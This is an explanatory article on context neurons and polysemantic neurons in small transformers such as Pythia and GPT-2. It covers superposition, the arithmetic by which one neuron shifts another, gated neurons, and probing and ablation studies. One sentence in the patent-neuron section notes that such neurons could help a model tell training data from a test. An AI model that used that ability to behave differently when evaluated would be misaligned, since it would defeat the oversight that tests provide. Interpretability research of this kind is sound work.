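# Context neurons and their effect on polysemantic neurons in small transformers

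## Neurons, features and context in small transformers

A context neuron is a unit inside a language model whose activation depends on a property of the surrounding text, such as its language or subject, rather than on any single word. Researchers have found such neurons for German, French, patent documents and the programming language Go, among others. Their output can raise or lower the response of neurons later in the model. Many of those later neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret and seemingly hard for the model to use. Information about the context might remove some of this ambiguity. There is little direct evidence for this, and the most detailed case concerns one German neuron in one model with 70 million parameters.

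### What one neuron computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. At each token it keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as a learned vector for that token. Each layer adds its output to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

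Two kinds of component write to the residual stream: attention heads and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, also known as feed-forward layers). Attention heads move information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current token's stream. MLP layers work on each token's stream separately. An MLP neuron can therefore respond to a passage being in German only if the current token indicates the language or attention heads have already brought in evidence from earlier tokens.

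An MLP layer consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron has an input vector **u**, an output vector **v** and a bias b. Given the stream **x** at some token, it computes:

z = **u** · LN(**x**) + b

a = GELU(z)

and it adds a**v** to the stream. This is the one-neuron version of the layer equation that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, write out in matrix form.

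LN stands for LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. This keeps the neuron's input in a steady range however large the stream has grown. The dot product then measures how far the normalised stream points along **u**, and the result, z, is the pre-activation. GELU (the Gaussian error linear unit) multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This makes it a soft threshold that maps 3 to almost exactly 3, −3 to almost exactly 0, and −1 to about −0.16. Many toy models instead use the cruder ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

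All the neurons in a layer compute at the same time, so none of them can affect another in that layer at the same token. But a neuron's output stays in the residual stream and changes the pre-activation of any neuron in a later layer whose input vector overlaps with it.

### Features that share a neuron

Gurnee and colleagues use "feature" to mean a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as being in French or being a plural noun, though they acknowledge that the field has no settled definition. A monosemantic neuron activates for exactly one feature, while a polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated ones.

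The researchers looked for neurons that detect 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose words mean something different together than apart. Many neurons separated a phrase almost perfectly from other word pairs sharing one of its words. Testing on those pairs alone would have made them look like dedicated phrase detectors, but on a much wider range of text they also fired on many unrelated strings. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the model Pythia 70M (the second layer, counting from 0) responds to "prime factors", to the fragment "International Coven", and to many other unrelated strings. When the team ran it over 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on the "he" of German words beginning "Schönhe", so those 20 examples alone would have wrongly suggested that it specializes in German vocabulary.

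Other neurons behave similarly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a neuron in a larger Llama model that has three distinct activation patterns, including one for irregular strings of letters.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, where one feature adds an unwanted signal to the reading of another. Suppose two features have directions of length 1 whose dot product is 0.1. When the second feature is present at strength 1 and the first is absent, a reading along the first direction still gives 0.1. A bias of −0.1 followed by a ReLU removes this false reading. It also lowers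 the reading of the first feature, when that feature is actually present, from 1 to 0.9, which the model can correct by scaling its weights up slightly.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of feature values x into a shorter vector Wx and then recover the list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each off-diagonal entry of WᵀW is the dot product of two feature directions, so it measures how much those two features interfere. With five features, two dimensions and every feature present on every input, the trained network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

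Rarity matters so much because interference does harm mainly when features coincide. Two features can share a single dimension if one points in the positive direction and the other in the negative. A ReLU on the value along that dimension then recovers the first feature, and a ReLU on its negative recovers the second, perfectly as long as only one is present. If both are present at equal strength, they cancel and the network loses both. If each feature occurs independently on 5% of inputs, exactly one is present on 9.5% of inputs and both are present on 0.25%, or one input in 400. Giving the whole dimension to one feature would mean missing the other on every input where it occurs, which is 5% of inputs.

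Gurnee and colleagues distinguish alternating interference, where one feature is present and the model has to detect that the other is absent, from simultaneous interference, where both are present and the model has to detect both. A threshold handles alternating interference easily, because it only needs to separate strong signals from weak ones. Simultaneous interference is much harder to handle, so the easiest features to combine are those that never occur together. Short token sequences have this property, since no token can complete both "prime factors" and "social security". Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in their toy networks, where mutually exclusive features tended to end up on interfering directions. Features from different kinds of text, such as a German word ending and a Python keyword, also seldom fall on the same token.

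### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must respond to more than one feature. But a polysemantic neuron does not prove that the layer represents more features than it has neurons, because polysemanticity can arise in at least three other ways.

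A layer may have fewer features than neurons and still represent them along directions that do not align with individual neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) treats polysemanticity as a consequence of this freedom to change the basis, which GELU restricts only somewhat. Applying GELU to each neuron separately encourages training to align features with neurons, but only weakly if the features rarely occur together. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which initialisation alone produced polysemantic neurons in networks with spare capacity. A neuron can also look polysemantic in a network that multiplies two numbers. The network can compute xy as ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²], with some neurons responding to x + y. These neurons fire when either number is large, so they look polysemantic even though the problem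 involves only two quantities and the network has compressed nothing.

Some features may also not be directions. If moderate activation of a neuron stood for one thing and strong activation for another, the neuron would have two meanings that no linear readout could separate. Networks probably do some of this, but the success of linear methods at extracting information from them suggests that it is not the main way they represent features.

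A stranger possibility is that the neurons form a code with no meaningful features. A network could memorise its data by giving each item an arbitrary binary label and using each neuron for one digit. Each neuron would then fire for many unrelated items. Theorists have designed similar networks on paper, but these often need more numerical precision than real models have. A looser version of this code might still occur when a model has to memorise a lot of data with no pattern.

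I̶t is hard to get a neuron as flagrant as number 111 out of any of these.

Bricken and colleagues found another mechanism in experiments. They trained models so sparse that only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They attribute this to cross-entropy, the standard training loss for language models. For example, a model might have a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model is certain of the right token a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is only ln 2, about 0.69, so training favors the polysemantic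 neuron.

Some apparent polysemanticity may come from the way researchers measure it. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, note that a neuron active for both the financial and riverside meanings of "bank" may be responding to the word form. Across models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, they found more overlap between different meanings of the same word than between different words with the same meaning. A neuron of this kind responds consistently to a word that is itself ambiguous, so the rest of the model must still distinguish the word's meanings.

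### What context could settle

When neuron 111 fires, it writes a multiple of the same output vector whether the text is about arithmetic or a treaty. How can later layers use this output?

One answer is to read several neurons together. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security" but also to unrelated triggers, so no single neuron identifies the phrase reliably. Because the unrelated triggers differ from neuron to neuron, the sum of the three activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination the team observed.

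Context offers another way to resolve the ambiguity of a polysemantic neuron. The same paper describes a thought experiment in which a model has 100 neurons, each representing one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The two kinds of text don't occur together, and the residual stream could already carry a signal for which one the model is processing. Later components could use this signal alongside the 100 neurons to determine which feature is present. The paper also discusses a more realistic example, the token "Die", which is an article in German but relates to death or dice in English. Earlier work had observed neurons that distinguish such uses. A neuron can do this by combining a signal for the token with a signal for the language, with its bias set so that neither signal alone activates it.

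The context signal can help later layers interpret a polysemantic neuron that has already fired, or it can raise or lower that neuron's pre-activation and so determine whether it fires. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, found evidence of gating by context in Pythia 70M, where late-layer neurons help predict how certain German sequences continue only while an earlier German neuron is active. They speculate that this arrangement reduces interference. Both mechanisms depend on the context neuron responding only to its context, since unrelated triggers would make its signal ambiguous too.

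### The models

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues take synthetic features as input instead of language. The researchers choose the number, rarity and importance of these features, so they know the right answer in advance. One-layer transformers trained on real text are more complex, such as the one Bricken and colleagues studied, which has one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons.

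Pythia 70M is a complete but weak language model. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order, with 154 saved snapshots of each so that others can study how training unfolds. The data come from the Pile, a public and mostly English collection that also includes program code and European Parliament proceedings in many languages, so tracking German can help even a small model predict its training text. The 70M model has 6 layers, a residual stream of 512 dimensions and 2,048 neurons per layer, or 12,288 in total. In the Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel on the same input. As a result, neurons in layer 0 receive information only about the current token, and layer 1 is the first layer where neurons can depend on earlier words.

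GPT-2 Small, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-2 models, has 124 million parameters and 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. In each layer, the attention heads run before the MLP, so even first-layer neurons can draw on the surrounding text.

Researchers study small transformers because they are easier to analyze than large ones. Elhage and colleagues chose very small transformers for their 2021 framework because modern ones are too large and complicated to take apart, and they hoped to find simple patterns that would carry over to larger models. A researcher can go through 12,288 neurons one at a time, switch any of them off and measure how much worse the model performs.

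The findings may not carry over to other models. The toy-model work calls it "very unclear" what generalises to real networks. Gurnee and colleagues expect their basic insights to hold for frontier systems, but the seven Pythia models they tested have at most 6.9 billion parameters and share one design and one training set. They also saw representations change with size. Some features gain a dedicated neuron only in larger models, while others split. For example, a small model may have one neuron for text in capitals, and a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. A larger model might likewise divide the work of a 70-million-parameter model's context neuron among many narrower neurons.

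## A worked example of one neuron raising or lowering another

For any two neurons in different layers, a short formula gives the size and sign of the earlier neuron's effect on the later one through the residual stream.

### The shift

Call the earlier unit the context neuron and the later one the target neuron. Every step of the target's LayerNorm can go into its own weights, except the division by s, the standard deviation of the stream's entries. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, fold the learned scale and offset into the weights in this way, and the subtraction of the mean can go the same way. If **w** is the adjusted input vector and b the adjusted bias, the target's pre-activation is:

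z = (**w** · **x**) / s + b

The stream **x** is a sum of everything that earlier components have written, so the dot product splits into one term per component. A context neuron with activation a and output vector **v** has written a**v**. Its term is the shift:

shift = a (**w** · **v**) / s

The dot product **w** · **v** is fixed after training, while a and s vary from token to token. When the context neuron is active, a positive dot product raises the target's pre-activation and a negative one lowers it. When the context neuron is inactive, a is close to 0, so the shift is too.

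Suppose the context neuron has activation 4 and an output vector of length 1, the target's input vector has length 3, the cosine of the angle between them is 0.25, and s is 1.5. The dot product is 0.75, and the shift is 4 × 0.75 / 1.5 = 2. These numbers are invented, but a cosine of 0.25 would be a strong alignment in a stream of 512 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.044, positive or negative. A cosine of that size would still give a shift of about 0.35 up or down. An active context neuron therefore shifts almost every later neuron a little, and many of these small shifts may be by-products of crowding that serve no computation.

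The formula leaves out two effects of removing the context neuron. The first is that s changes, and with it every other term in the sum. In this example the stream has a length of about 34, and the context neuron's contribution has a length of 4. If that contribution is perpendicular to the rest, removing it lowers s by only 0.7%, which would change a contribution of 3 from elsewhere by 0.02. The second effect, which can matter more, is that attention heads and neurons in the layers between the context neuron and the target also respond to the context neuron, and their outputs reach the target. Removing a context neuron in a real model can therefore change a target by more or less than the formula predicts, or in the opposite direction.

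### A German neuron and a target with two meanings

This example is also invented. A target neuron has a bias of −4. A certain German trigram (a sequence of three tokens) and an unrelated phrase from program code each add 3 to its pre-activation. An earlier German neuron adds 2 when the text is German and nothing otherwise.

| Text | Phrase ending at this token | Pre-activation | Output of GELU |
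|---|---|---|---|
| German | trigram | −4 + 3 + 2 = 1 | 0.84 |
| English | trigram | −4 + 3 = −1 | −0.16 |
| German | code phrase | −4 + 3 + 2 = 1 | 0.84 |
| Program code | code phrase | −4 + 3 = −1 | −0.16 |
| German | neither | −4 + 2 = −2 | −0.05 |
| English | neither | −4 | 0.00 |

The trigram activates the target neuron in German text but barely activates it in English text. In effect, the German neuron raises the target's bias from −4 to −2 while the text is German.

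The effect of the same shift of 2 depends on the target neuron's pre-activation before the shift. The output changes by 0.05 when no phrase is present and by 1 when the trigram is present. If other inputs had already brought the pre-activation to 3, the output would change by almost the full 2. A context neuron with a large shift may therefore appear to do nothing on most German tokens.

A strongly negative bias is plausible for a neuron that detects short phrases. Gurnee and colleagues' idealised method for detecting many token sequences with shared neurons requires large input weights and large negative biases. When they multiplied each neuron's bias by the length of its input vector in the seven Pythia models, the early layers stood out with strongly negative products, as the method predicts. The evidence is weaker for later layers, which are the only ones a mid-layer context neuron can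 affect.

### Suppression

A context neuron can also keep a target neuron from firing. In this example, the two phrases still add 3 each, but the target's bias is raised to −2, so either phrase gives 1 and fires the target by default. An earlier neuron is active on program code and shifts the target's input by −2. In code, the code phrase gives −2 + 3 − 2 = −1, and the target's output is −0.16. In German, the code neuron is inactive, so the trigram gives 1 and the output is 0.84.

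This target also fires for the trigram in English text, which the German neuron would have prevented. An amplifying neuron lets the target respond in one kind of text, while a suppressing neuron stops it in one kind. If a model read only German and English, the two arrangements could be identical. For example, a bias of −4 with +2 in German gives the same totals as a bias of −2 with −2 in English. The sign of the shift alone therefore does not show which text the target is useful for.

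Training produces this general kind of suppression in at least one toy network. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of many rare features. A separate circuit for each feature would need two ReLU neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, but the network had too few, so the features shared neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes one result of this sharing, in which a feature excites another feature's output while a second neuron inhibits that output. The output's ReLU then sets any negative total to zero. The inhibiting neuron responds to particular feature values and not to a context, so it resembles a context neuron only in the arithmetic.

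### Why the shift cannot choose between meanings

The shift depends only on the context neuron's activation, two fixed vectors and the scale s, so it is the same whichever phrase is present. A positive shift therefore makes a polysemantic neuron more responsive to all of its meanings. For example, the German neuron adds 2 for both the trigram and the code phrase, so a German web page that quotes the code phrase will fire the target.

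The scheme still works because the target neuron's two meanings are not equally common in German. Suppose half of a model's text is German and half is code, the trigram ends at one in every 1,000 tokens of German, and the code phrase ends at one in every 1,000 tokens of code but only one in a million tokens of German. If the target fired for both phrases everywhere, about half of its firings would be for the code phrase. With the German neuron in place, about 99.9% of its firings are for the trigram. The target is still polysemantic on German text with code phrases pasted in, but it is nearly monosemantic on the text the model actually processes.

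The drawback is that the target no longer detects the code phrase in code, where that phrase is common. A code neuron that also adds 2 would restore this detection. The target would then fire for the trigram in German and for the code phrase in code, and later layers could distinguish these cases by reading the outputs of the German and code neurons, which are still in the residual stream.

Several target neurons together can also distinguish the trigram from the code phrase. If three neurons all respond to the trigram in German but each has a different second meaning, the trigram fires all three, for a total of 2.52. The code phrase fires only one and leaves the other two at −0.05, for a total of 0.75, so a later neuron with a threshold between these totals can separate them. Three neurons in a Pythia model identify "social security" together in this way, though no context neuron is known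 to be involved. Quirke and colleagues note that the German sequences they studied do not correspond to individual neurons, which would be consistent with a shared code of this kind.

### The threshold as a logical AND

Apart from the code phrase, the target computes an approximate logical AND: it fires if the text is German and the trigram is present. If the phrase contributes p and the context contributes c, the bias has to satisfy

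max(p, c) < −b < p + c

so that neither input reaches the threshold alone but both together do. With p = 3 and c = 2, −b can lie anywhere between 3 and 5. The width of this range is always the smaller of the two contributions, so a context neuron with a weak shift leaves little room for error.

The German neuron's activation also has to be fairly steady. If it fell from 4 to 0.5 on some token, the shift would fall from 2 to 0.25 and the full trigram would reach only −0.75. If it rose to 8, the shift would be 4 and would cancel the bias, so any small match would fire the target. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version of this point. For some pairs of features, each feature has a single cutoff that separates the inputs where it is present from those where it is absent, yet no MLP layer can make their AND separable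 in the same way. The paper therefore requires a readout to stay within a small error of 1 when the feature is present and of 0 when it is absent.

The threshold also filters out partial matches. Suppose each token of the trigram contributes 1. In German text, two matching tokens bring the target's input to 0, which GELU maps to 0, and in English text they bring it only to −2. Interference from other features could bring the input closer to the level of a full match. If unrelated English text adds 2.5, a target with no context neuron and a bias of −2 would reach 0.5 and produce a false output of 0.35, whereas one that depends on the German neuron would stay at −1.5 and produce −0.10. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the German neuron in Pythia 70M helps in this way, but they did not measure the interference. The filter is imperfect because GELU gives small negative outputs just below the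 threshold.

### Many ANDs from few neurons

A language model would need many such combinations, for different contexts and phrases. If each feature is either 0 or 1, one ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two features exactly, as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so giving each pair its own neuron would soon require too many neurons.

Hänni and colleagues showed that a group of neurons can compute an AND together when only a few features are present at once. In their construction, each neuron connects to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of its features are present. To read the AND of German and the trigram, one averages all the neurons that connect to both. Suppose there are 20 of these, and 2 of them also connect to the code phrase. When German and the trigram are present, all 20 neurons output 1, so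 the average is 1. When German and the code phrase are present, only 2 of the 20 fire, and the average is 0.1. The code phrase still makes individual neurons fire when the trigram is absent, as in the example above, but it hardly affects the average.

Context features make this arrangement somewhat less reliable because they stay on for so long. Throughout a German passage, every neuron connected to the German feature will fire if any one of its other features is present. Averaging still works as long as few features are present at each token.

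The proofs show that such networks exist, but they give the number of neurons required only for very large numbers of features. If the features arrive on separate inputs, the required number of neurons grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of features. If they arrive in superposition, as they would in a residual stream, it grows roughly with the square root. Shi and colleagues point out that this is far from a practical estimate, because the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that a layer can store a number of sparse features that grows exponentially with its width, but a network of fixed depth and precision that must be able to compute any given list of ANDs can handle a number that grows only about as fast as the square of its width. A network trained for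 one particular list may need fewer neurons.

It is also unclear how much of this a trained model needs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) treats the readout in this problem as a stand-in for later layers that use a large fraction of all possible ANDs. A model that reads German needs the AND of German with many German phrases, but has little use for the AND of German with most code phrases.

Whether training finds shared solutions seems to depend on details such as how error is measured. Shi and colleagues discuss a study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. With the usual squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When the researchers raised the error to the fourth power, which penalizes large mistakes more, the network used 5 to 7 neurons for each feature, and each neuron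 served 10 to 12 features. That resembles the shared code in the construction, though the task involved no ANDs.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a suitable linear map can read every pairwise AND from a wide enough layer with random weights. Being able to read "German and this trigram" from a layer's activations therefore does not show that training put it there or that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues argue that showing this requires evidence about later computation, such as a prediction that disappears when someone switches off the German neuron.

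### Modulation through the LayerNorm scale

A neuron can also affect a target when its output vector is perpendicular to the target's input vector. Its direct contribution to z is then 0, but if the vector it writes is large, it increases the scale s, which divides every contribution from the stream but not the bias. The other contributions therefore shrink. In the example, the trigram and the German neuron together add 5 to a bias of −4. If s grows by a quarter, they add only 4, and the target's output falls from 0.84 to 0.

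The same change in s applies to everything that reads the stream at that point, so it cannot single out one target. Even a one-quarter increase in s takes a large vector, since a perpendicular vector has to be three-quarters as long as the rest of the stream.

Entropy neurons are the best-documented case. They are in a model's last layer and have unusually long output vectors that barely point towards any token. Earlier researchers had found them and suggested that they control the entropy of the model's predictions, or how spread out those predictions are. Stolfo and colleagues found that these neurons write almost entirely into directions that have little effect on the token scores when the unembedding matrix computes them from the final stream. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. Writing into them raises the scale by which the final LayerNorm divides the stream, which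 shrinks all the token scores together. If three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, the model gives the first a probability of 87%. Halving the scores lowers this to 67% without changing the order of the tokens.

To test this, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss twice, once normally and once with the LayerNorm denominator held fixed. Fixing the denominator made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, but it substantially reduced the effect of six entropy neurons, leaving only a small fraction for some of them. The researchers found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. Some entropy neurons also respond to the wider text. When a passage repeats an earlier sequence, they lower the model's confidence in the continuation, which limits the loss if the repetition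 breaks off.

Stolfo and colleagues looked only at the last layer, where the result goes only to the unembedding. A long vector written in an earlier layer would in principle weaken the inputs of every neuron in the following layers, but their experiments do not show that models do this. The test does support treating s as fixed for ordinary neurons, at least in the last layer, with little loss of accuracy.

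### Gated neurons

The Pythia and GPT-2 models use plain GELU neurons, for which context has to work by addition. Many newer models, including Llama, Gemma and OLMo, have gated neurons that multiply two readings of the stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write out the common SwiGLU version, in which a neuron with input vectors **g** (the gate) and **u** adds

Swish(**g** · **x**) × (**u** · **x**) × **v**

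to the stream, where **x** is the normalised stream. Swish(y) = y / (1 + e⁻ʸ) is a soft threshold much like GELU.

Multiplication is a more direct way to compute an AND. Suppose the gate input is 2 in German text and −2 elsewhere, and the other input is 3 when the trigram is present. The activation function turns the gate inputs into 1.76 and −0.24, so when the trigram is present, the neuron's activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28 in German and −0.24 × 3 = −0.72 elsewhere. If the other input is 0, the activation is 0 whatever the gate's value.

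Gating also lets the same change in context raise the neuron's activation for one meaning and lower it for the other, which a shift in the pre-activation of a plain neuron cannot do. Suppose the second input is 3 for the trigram and −3 for the code phrase. If an earlier German neuron raises the gate from −2 to 2, the activation rises from −0.72 to 5.28 for the trigram and falls from 0.72 to −5.28 for the code phrase.

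Each of the two readings can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations:

| Gate | Other input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive, can be large |
| positive | negative | negative, can be large |
| negative | positive | negative, usually small |
| negative | negative | positive, usually small |

Gerstner and Schütze built their tool to show examples of all four. They ran OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers, on about 20 million tokens and examined a last-layer neuron whose output vector promotes the word "again". Both of its input vectors point away from "again", so they expected the two readings to share a sign and the activation to be mostly positive. But 67.7% of its activations had a positive gate and a negative second input, and the strongest of these usually came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead".

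The connection to "again" was clearest when both readings were negative, which happened 17.34% of the time. The strongest activations of this kind often came where "again" was a likely next word, for example after "once". When the stream already points towards "again", both readings are negative, so their product is positive and the neuron strengthens the prediction. These activations never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's overall extremes were 3.48 and −5.12, so they would not have appeared in a list of its strongest activations in either direction.

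## Neurons for French, Go code and patents in the Pythia models

The German neuron in the worked example is imaginary, but Gurnee and colleagues found real context neurons in the Pythia models. They had reason to expect that a feature like French could have its own neuron, because the language of a passage matters for predicting nearly every token in it and is hard to store on shared neurons. Short phrases are easier to store this way because they never occur at the same time. To detect French, a model has to combine many small pieces of evidence, so it may track something closer to a probability, and a low value of that signal looks much like interference.

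### Sparse probing

The team trained probes to find such neurons. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's internal activations. Unlike an ordinary probe, which can use every neuron in a layer, a k-sparse probe can use at most k of them, so it also shows where in the layer the information is.

The researchers started with three sets of labelled text. The first had 28,084 passages in nine natural languages, taken from the European Parliament proceedings in the Pile. The second had 5,397 passages in nine programming languages, taken from GitHub files that a code-recognition program had classified with more than 90% confidence. The third had 8,413 passages from nine parts of the Pile, including patents, Wikipedia and the Enron emails. Each label became a separate yes-or-no task, such as whether a passage is in French.

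They then ran each passage through the model and averaged each neuron's activation over the passage. For one layer of Pythia 70M, this gives 2,048 numbers per passage.

The next step is to choose k neurons. Such a layer has 2,048 options for k = 1 and about 1.4 billion for k = 3. The simplest shortcut ranks the neurons by how much their average activation differs between French and other passages, and keeps the top k. The team also tried slower methods, including an exact search that is guaranteed to find the best set if it finishes in time. The simple ranking did nearly as well as the slower methods.

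Finally, a logistic regression on the chosen neurons gives the probability that a passage is French:

p = σ(w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ + c)

Here the a's are the neurons' average activations, the w's and c are fitted numbers, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers scored each probe on passages they had kept out of the fitting. Their measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged passages that really are French) with recall (the share of French passages that the probe flags):

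F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 of 900 test passages are French. A probe that flags 90 of the French passages and 10 of the others has precision, recall and F1 of 0.9. A probe that never flags anything classifies 89% of the passages correctly, but its recall and F1 are 0.

With k = 1, the formula reduces to a cutoff on one neuron, so a high score means that this neuron alone separates French from everything else in the test. A high score at a larger k is more ambiguous. Suppose no single neuron detects athletes well but five together do. The five might be polysemantic neurons that share the feature, or each might cleanly detect the athletes of one sport. Checking whether only one of them fires for each athlete can distinguish these possibilities. This check doesn't resolve the ambiguity for a feature like "living female footballer", because a probe could combine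 separate neurons for living people, women and football even if the model never does.

Larger probes also pick up information that is spread thinly across a layer. Averaged over models and features, the best single neuron reached an F1 of 0.83, against 0.57 for a random one. With eight neurons the figures were 0.89 and 0.76, so the gap halved.

Even a perfect score at k = 1 does not show that only one neuron carries the signal. If ten neurons carry it, a probe that uses just one of them can still score perfectly.

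### A neuron for each context

The team used probes to find neurons that fire almost only in French, in Go code or in documents from the US patent office. The probes scored neurons on averaged activations, and a neuron that responds only to French nouns would also have a high average on French passages. To check for this, the team recorded the activation on every token and compared the same token across contexts.

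The clearest example is 1B.L6.N3108, neuron 3108 in layer 6 of the 16-layer model Pythia 1B. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but the neuron fires on it only when the surrounding code is Go. The researchers suggest that one role of such neurons is to disambiguate tokens. The token "return" doesn't show which language the code is in, but the language affects what is likely to follow. In Go, "return" often precedes "nil" or "err", which would be odd in Python.

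The patent neuron detects a kind of document instead of a language. Patents are written in ordinary English, so the neuron must respond to vocabulary or style. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons could be a minimal precursor of situational awareness, because a model could use them to detect whether a text comes from its training data or from a test.

The paper shows 21 further examples. The natural language examples come from the 70M model, the code examples from the 1B model and the document source examples from the 6.9B model.

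### Switching a context neuron off

A neuron may detect its context well and still have no effect on the model's predictions. To test for an effect, the researchers fixed a context neuron's activation at 0 on every token and measured the change in loss. The loss rose markedly on text of the neuron's own kind and hardly at all elsewhere. The small change elsewhere is nearly guaranteed, because a neuron that is already close to 0 on English text makes little difference there when set to 0. The rise within the context shows that the model's predictions depend on the neuron.

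In Pythia 70M, removing one neuron raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token. If the loss started at 3, an 8% rise would cut that probability by about 21% on a typical token. In Pythia 6.9B, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%, which would cut the probability by about 0.6% from the same starting loss.

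These two figures may measure different things. The paper reports the 8% for French text but does not specify the text used for the 0.2%, and the further neurons it describes in the 6.9B model all detect document sources. Detecting that a passage is a patent might help the model less than detecting that it is French.

If the features are comparable, redundancy is the most natural explanation. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and removing one did 40 times less damage. With only two data points, the similarity between these ratios could be a coincidence, but a larger model has room for several French neurons, or narrower ones for different kinds of French text, and a k = 1 probe would still select only one of them.

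There is some evidence for this kind of backup in another model. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, removing several French features together affected the loss on French text more than their separate effects would suggest. There was no such effect on other languages. This would happen if each feature could partly compensate for the removal of the others. However, these features come from a sparse autoencoder and are not neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that breaks a model's activations down into a longer list of features, few of which are active at once.

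Gurnee and colleagues' ablation measures a neuron's total effect but doesn't show how that effect arises. The French neuron might raise the scores of French tokens directly or shift the pre-activations of later neurons. Quirke and colleagues later measured these two effects separately for a German neuron in Pythia 70M.

### Neurons that respond to many phrases

The early layers of the same models look very different. They are where the team found polysemantic phrase detectors such as neuron 111.

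For each of the 21 two-word phrases, the team collected 2,000 short passages ending in the phrase, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in a different word followed by its second word. They then probed the activations at the last token. In ordinary text, some of the neurons that passed this test fired more strongly for unrelated strings than for the phrase.

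Adding neurons' activations together works even when each neuron responds most strongly to an unrelated phrase. Suppose three neurons each reach 2 on "social security" and 3 on a different unrelated phrase that the other two don't respond to. Their sum is 6 for "social security" and 3 for each of the other phrases. The real neurons are messier, but the paper gives examples for all 21 phrases from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B.

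To test whether the features line up with individual neurons, the researchers compared the 50 best neurons in each of several early layers of Pythia 1B with the 50 best random mixtures of neurons. The individual neurons were better detectors, which suggests that they are meaningful units even though each responds to many things. Giving the probes more neurons also reduced their error up to a certain number, after which extra neurons no longer helped. The researchers think this number may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a phrase, which could be well above the minimum needed to recognise it.

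Their explanation for this is that early layers combine tokens into more useful units. For example, "Harvard" without a space before it reaches the model as "Har" and "vard". There are far more such words and phrases than neurons, so they have to share neurons.

Context could help to disambiguate polysemantic neurons like these. Neuron 111 also fires within certain German words, and a signal for German would help to separate those from "prime factors". But the study did not show any context neuron changing whether a polysemantic neuron fires or how later layers use its output.

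The context neurons in the paper are mostly in the middle layers, so they come too late to gate neurons in the early layers. For example, the Go neuron in layer 6 of Pythia 1B cannot gate the phrase neurons in layers 1 to 3. It could only help later layers interpret those neurons' output. Gating would require either an earlier context signal, perhaps from attention heads, or polysemantic target neurons in later layers.

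### Where the labels stop fitting

The label "French neuron" is approximate, because the neuron also fires on French names in English text and on other tokens strongly associated with France. Many of the code neurons, by contrast, stop firing inside comments, even though comments are part of the program.

These exceptions would affect any target neuron. A French name in an English article would briefly shift the target as if the text were French, and a comment in a Go program would remove the shift for Go code partway through the file.

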